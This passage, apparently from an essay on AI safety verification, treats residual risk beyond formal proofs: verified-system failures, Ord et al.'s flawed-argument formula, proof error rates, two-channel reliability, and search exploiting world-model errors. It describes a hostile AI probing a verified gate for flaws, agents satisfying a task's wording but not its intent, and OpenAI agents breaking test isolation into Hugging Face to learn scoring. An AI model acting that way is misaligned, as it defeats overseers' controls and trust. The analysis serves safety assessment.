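| seL4 on Little Bird | Programs stay in their compartments | Hackers failed to reach the flight controls | None found |
| Three distributed systems | Servers follow their protocols | 16 bugs, none in the protocols | Specification, machine, checking tools |
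| Rabin's encryption | Decrypting is as hard as factoring | An attacker can get the user to decrypt | Surroundings |
| OMS signatures | Forgery is hard | Researchers broke the scheme | Proof |
| Wi-Fi handshake | The key stays secret | Phones reinstalled old keys | Specification |
| Rowhammer and side channels | Programs cannot alter or read each other's memory | Bits flipped and timing leaked secrets | Machine |
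| libcrux and hpke-rs | Parts of the code meet their specifications | 13 vulnerabilities, 9 in unverified code | Machine, specification, proof |
| lean-zip | Decompression undoes compression | Two flaws, both in unverified code | Machine |
| Lean's kernel | Nothing; it checks other proofs | It accepted a contradiction | Proof |
| Erdős problems | The formal statement | Three of seven results fell short of the problem or needed interpretation | Specification |

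Verification works where people apply it, as its defenders say. When a sound checker had run, researchers hardly ever found the kind of bug that the theorem excluded, even when they searched for months. But sceptics are right that words like "provably secure" led people to expect more than the theorems covered. The practical lesson for engineers is to test hardest at the limits of what the proof covers, and to have someone other than the specification's author read it.

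The model of the surroundings (E) appears only once in the last column, but this is poor evidence that such models are reliable, because most of these theorems barely involve the surroundings. A compiler's proof, for example, covers programs and processors without describing the people who use them. A theorem about a general-purpose AI's effects would depend mostly on E, about which these cases provide the least evidence.

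The sample is also biased in other ways, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Researchers are more likely to publish a paper about a flaw in a "proved" system than about a verified program that has run for ten years without trouble, which makes verification look worse than it is. Verification may also look better than it is, because companies can hide failures in private code and many verified systems have never faced a determined attack. Developers also tend to verify small programs with clear specifications. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that people still disagree about whether the method is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

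Most of the record concerns software, because software is easy to test. Anyone can download lean-zip and run it 100 million times in a day, and when a run fails, others can repeat it exactly. Verified controllers for physical devices are rarer, and each trial takes time and equipment, so the incubator had only a handful of runs. The proof for the Mars lander covered software faults but not the landing. No comparable record exists for social outcomes, because nobody has deployed a system with a proved limit on how it will affect its users.

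## Whether the uncertainty outside the proof can be given a number

The record of verified software doesn't give a failure rate, but anyone who wants to bound the harm an AI might do needs some such figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include the chance that a safety argument is wrong, for risks that could kill billions of people. Write X for "the harm happens" and A for "the safety argument is sound", and read the bar as "given that":

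P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A proof provides only P(X | A). Suppose it limits the chance of harm to one in a billion, the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and harm has a 10% chance of following if it is. Then

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the proved limit. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make no visible difference, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve the risk. Even a proof that harm is impossible would leave the total at one in 10,000.

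Adding up the chances of a bad proof, specification or model, as in the opening section, treats every flaw as if it led to harm. Ord and colleagues' formula is less pessimistic, but it needs a value for P(X | not A), the probability of harm if the safety argument is flawed, which they consider the hardest part to estimate. A machine with a flawed safety proof may still be safe, so people have to estimate the danger from whatever else they know about it. They know a lot about water tanks, but they disagree about how dangerous a new and very capable AI would be.

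### Thirty steps about strange matter

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A 1999 analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. It relied on cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars we can see. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the yearly risk.

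The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion a year. So experts had missed a serious gap, but their conclusion still held. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows why P(X | not A) matters as much as P(not A).

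Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety analysis, said at a conference that the odds were below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists never published such a figure, and it is hard to see how they could have defended it, since any human argument has a far greater chance of being mistaken.

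The published analysis was more convincing because it had several arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they lost their charge too, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

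Ord and colleagues still wanted more assurance. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They called these numbers illustrative, but said nobody had justified a figure that low.

One objection is that ignorance might as easily lower the risk as raise it. That is true of an estimate of 10%, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. A second objection is that the same reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. This reply works because pencils have no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, so it offers no reassurance about an AI that does.

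Their own argument might be wrong too. In their main example, they raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

### How often proofs are wrong

Estimates of P(not A) depend heavily on what counts as a flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Share |
|---|---|
| Journals retracted the paper (biomedicine) | 0.006% |
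| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| A published mathematical result is false | 13% (11 of 84) |
| A published mathematical proof or result contains an error | 33% (28 of 84) |
| A formal statement is wrong after experts have reviewed it | 22% (11 of 50) |

The retraction figures come from a study cited by Ord and colleagues, who treat such rates as a lower limit on how often arguments are wrong, because an argument can be wrong without anyone noticing or retracting it.

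The figures of 13% and 33% come from *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through all 84 reviews that George Bergman, an unusually careful mathematician, had written for a reviewing journal. Lamport counted an error when a paper contained a false statement that its author had believed. The sample covers one reviewer's specialty, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were merely misprints. Two of the results were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors, so mistakes in mathematics aren't independent either.

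Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, had an AI system screen a much larger number of papers, and it flagged errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems. This is weak evidence because the article gives the error rate for another field as both 6.1% and 0%, and in several of its own examples the AI's mathematics was also wrong.

Flawed proofs usually have true conclusions, according to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, which collects anecdotes on the subject. The mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers for their German publishers, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. That suggests P(X | not A) is low in mathematics, perhaps because good mathematicians sense what is true before they can prove it. Nobody has had the chance to develop that sense for claims about the safety of very capable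 AI.

Newer papers also have this problem. *Proof errors*, a list kept by the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein, includes an October 2026 report of counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about finite simple groups. AI-written mathematics has errors too. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, and revised 14 others.

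A proof checker removes most mistakes in the reasoning, but people still have to write the statement to be proved. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand. They reviewed every translation in depth, and an audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The maintainers of another collection, which has 3,604 formal statements, have merged 511 corrections.

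Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody has found another since. But if somebody has checked all 50 statements well enough to find any errors, finding none shows only that the error rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. A safety specification is probably harder to get right than a theorem from a leading journal, whose authors can at least tell a translator what they meant. Putting the chance that a safety argument is flawed at 0.1% therefore looks optimistic unless several groups have tried hard to find a flaw.

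### A component that may be perfect

Engineers sometimes get a very low failure rate by combining two parts, neither of which is reliable enough by itself. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can shut down the reactor in an emergency, and the reactor is in danger only if both fail. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. The other is much simpler and uses no software.

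As with the tank's two switches, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1% of emergencies are hard, and each of two complex systems fails in 10% of the hard ones and in none of the others. Each system then fails in one emergency in 1,000, and multiplying those rates implies that both fail in one in a million. But if the failures are independent within the hard emergencies, both systems fail in 1% of those, which is one emergency in 10,000.

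Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They call a component *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. A very simple component is "possibly perfect", and an assessor can assign a probability that it is imperfect. Let pA be the chance that the complex system fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and pB the chance that the simple one is imperfect.

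1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail, and the simple system can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The chance of danger is then the chance that the complex system fails *and* the simple one is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple system, whichever emergency occurs. To someone who already knows pA, it gives no further information about whether the complex system will fail this time.
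4. The chance of danger is therefore at most pA × pB.

If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000. Establishing that figure for the pair directly would take far more testing.

In the theorem, "perfect" means doing what safety really requires, so a formal proof is strong evidence of perfection but can't establish it when the specification may be wrong. The theorem also treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be connected. For example, if the complex system fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems.

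Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for the chance of a fault that affects both systems, which makes the limit roughly C + pA × pB. If C is one in 100,000, the limit in the example is two in 100,000. Improving either system can't bring the limit below C.

An incident on an Airbus A340 illustrates what C has to cover. In February 2005 two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed. Each part may have met its own requirements. The mistake was in the designers' method for deciding which computer was healthy, and it disabled the backup as well as the main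 system. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby think that values of pB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for thoroughly verified software. They admit that people have no experience of assessing such probabilities, so they used the most cautious value in their example. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis to components that are only "quasi-perfect", because the connection between an assessor's two beliefs was still a problem.

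Another method does not assume that the beliefs are independent. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that both are below that figure, and therefore that the pair fails less than once in 100 million emergencies. Littlewood and Rushby call this rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". But by Ord and colleagues' formula, the remaining 15% doubt matters far more than the one in 100 million.

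### When a search finds the errors

The design used at Sizewell resembles an AI behind a verified gate, with the AI as the complex system and the gate as the simple one. Suppose that in tests the AI proposes something harmful in one request out of 1,000, and that the gate has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of harm per request. But step 3 of the theorem assumes that a flaw in the gate does not affect when the AI misbehaves. An AI that looks for flaws and misbehaves once it finds one breaks that assumption. Harm could then be almost certain if the gate is flawed, so the limit rises to 1%.

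This is the hardest objection to putting a number on residual risk, and it doesn't require a hostile AI. Suppose that one plan in a million looks safe only because of an error in the world model. The chance that n randomly generated plans include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one looks safe only because of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
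| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A bad plan does harm only if the search picks it. If the error is unrelated to how the search ranks plans, the chosen plan is still bad only one time in a million. But errors often make bad plans look attractive. A model that leaves out a shortcut's damage will predict that the shortcut is fast, efficient and harmless, and a search for the best plan will probably choose it.

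Simulated evolution provides some of the clearest examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which virtual creatures evolved to exploit faults in the simulated physics. The computer artist Karl Sims bred swimmers in a simulator that used Euler's method, which updates positions and speeds in small steps. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds.

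The extra energy comes from Euler's method. When a part swings back and forth without friction, the method multiplies its energy by 1 + θ² at each jump, where θ is the angle of its cycle, in radians, that the part moves through in that jump. A slow part that takes 1,000 jumps per cycle gains about 4% in energy each cycle, while a fast one that takes ten jumps ends each cycle with 28 times the energy it had at the start. Someone testing the simulator with slow movements would see only a small error, but evolution favours whichever creature gains the most from that error.

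Planners that use learned world models have the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner which adjusts its actions to get the best prediction tends to move into situations unlike those the model learned from, where the model's errors are large. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often this spoils the result in planners that revise each plan over several rounds. Among problems that the plan from at least one round would have solved, the final plan failed at reported rates including 52%, 16% and 7%. Further searching therefore sometimes replaced a plan that worked with one that worked only in the model.

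Better average accuracy doesn't necessarily make a world model safer to plan with. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that good performance is necessary for efficient planning but not enough for safe planning, and defines safety by how a model ranks the choices. A model can be accurate about nearly every plan and still rank a disastrous one highest.

Recent AI agents also sometimes satisfy the wording of a task but not its intent. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model asked to prove a theorem sometimes proves an easier version without showing that the two are equivalent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Any safety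 estimate that assumed they were isolated would have been wrong.

Experts disagree about how well people would cope with such an AI. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a $256 bet between two people who work on formal proof, over whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof of an important result will withstand at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Both expect AIs to cheat, but the one betting against it thinks that cheating leaves detectable signs. For example, the faulty definition behind the false Collatz disproof causes an error as soon as somebody writes it out as ordinary source code. Kumar knew that this disproof was invalid when he published it, so it isn't a case of an AI deceiving its user. The disagreement between two well-informed people suggests that any precise probability here would be a guess.

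### Keeping a search away from the errors

A search can't exploit a sound model. An AI could try ten million controllers that follow the tank's 47-degree rule, and none would overheat the water in the model. The danger comes from what the model leaves out, such as wear on the switch.

Developers can also limit the search. If one plan in a million is bad and they draw 1,000 plans at random for the AI to choose from, the chance that it chooses a bad one is at most 1,000 times one in a million, or 0.1%, however cleverly it chooses. The drawback is that the best of 1,000 plans is usually worse than the best of ten million. Developers must also draw the plans from a source that nobody has optimised, and they must know that the rate of bad plans really is one in a million. Measuring that rate by trial takes millions of random plans and a reliable way to recognise the bad ones.

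Ammann's proposal to demand provably unique solutions gives a similar limit. Suppose that one task in a million has a unique solution that is dangerous for reasons missing from the specification. If people choose 1,000 tasks without the AI's influence, the chance that any of them has such a solution is at most 0.1%, whatever the AI does. A hostile AI could solve only the dangerous tasks and refuse the rest, but it couldn't add more of them. The limit holds even if the tasks aren't independent, but it fails if the AI can influence which tasks people set.

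Other remedies try to catch the errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* proposes training the model on the situations its own planner reaches, which makes sense where failed attempts do little damage, such as in a simulator. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* infers which actions would produce the model's predicted states and checks whether they match the plan. If the model predicts one state for every five actions, the check can recover only the sum of those actions, so it can miss changes that cancel out. A runtime monitor can also help if the harm isn't immediate. But once a developer rejects every plan that fails a check, the search starts to favour plans that pass it for the wrong reasons, so the check's error rate on ordinary plans no longer applies.

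### Measurements, conventions and guesses

Good evidence supports some of the numbers in these calculations. Engineers can measure how often a switch sticks. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support claims of failure rates as low as about one in 10,000, if the tests resemble real use and somebody can tell when the system has failed. Audits like Browning and colleagues' can estimate how often a particular kind of formal statement is wrong.

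The figure for C is more of a convention. Assessors in British civil nuclear power don't normally accept a figure below the recommended limit of one in 100,000 for faults shared by several systems. The limit reflects a judgement that some doubt will always remain, rather than a count of accidents. It can still be useful because it stops engineers from arguing the risk down to whatever the project needs.

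Nobody has comparable evidence for the chance that a world model omits something a very capable AI could exploit, or for the chance of catastrophe if it does. These figures are best treated as Knightian uncertainty. Suppose reviewers can say only that the safety argument has between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would lead to harm between 0.1% and 10% of the time. If the proved limit on risk is negligible, the total risk is between one in ten million and one in 1,000. If the AI may be searching for flaws, nobody can defend the 10% figure. A flaw might then always lead to harm, so the upper limit on the total risk becomes 1%.

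Ord and colleagues suggest some ways to turn guesses into estimates. Separate teams can repeat the calculations, and one group can try to show that the danger is real while another defends the assessment. If a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. For example, a power grid model that predicts ten minor faults a year becomes more credible if about ten occur and less credible if fifty do. This check is much less useful for an AI that behaves well until it can do serious harm, because there may be no minor failures of that kind to count.

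A certificate like Dalrymple and colleagues' example, which limits the probability of harm to one in 100,000, can therefore describe the real risk only if the world model and the specification are less likely than that to fail in a harmful way. British assessors will not normally accept a figure lower than one in 100,000 for faults shared by a reactor's shutdown systems, whose designers don't have to model a society or an opponent looking for their mistakes.
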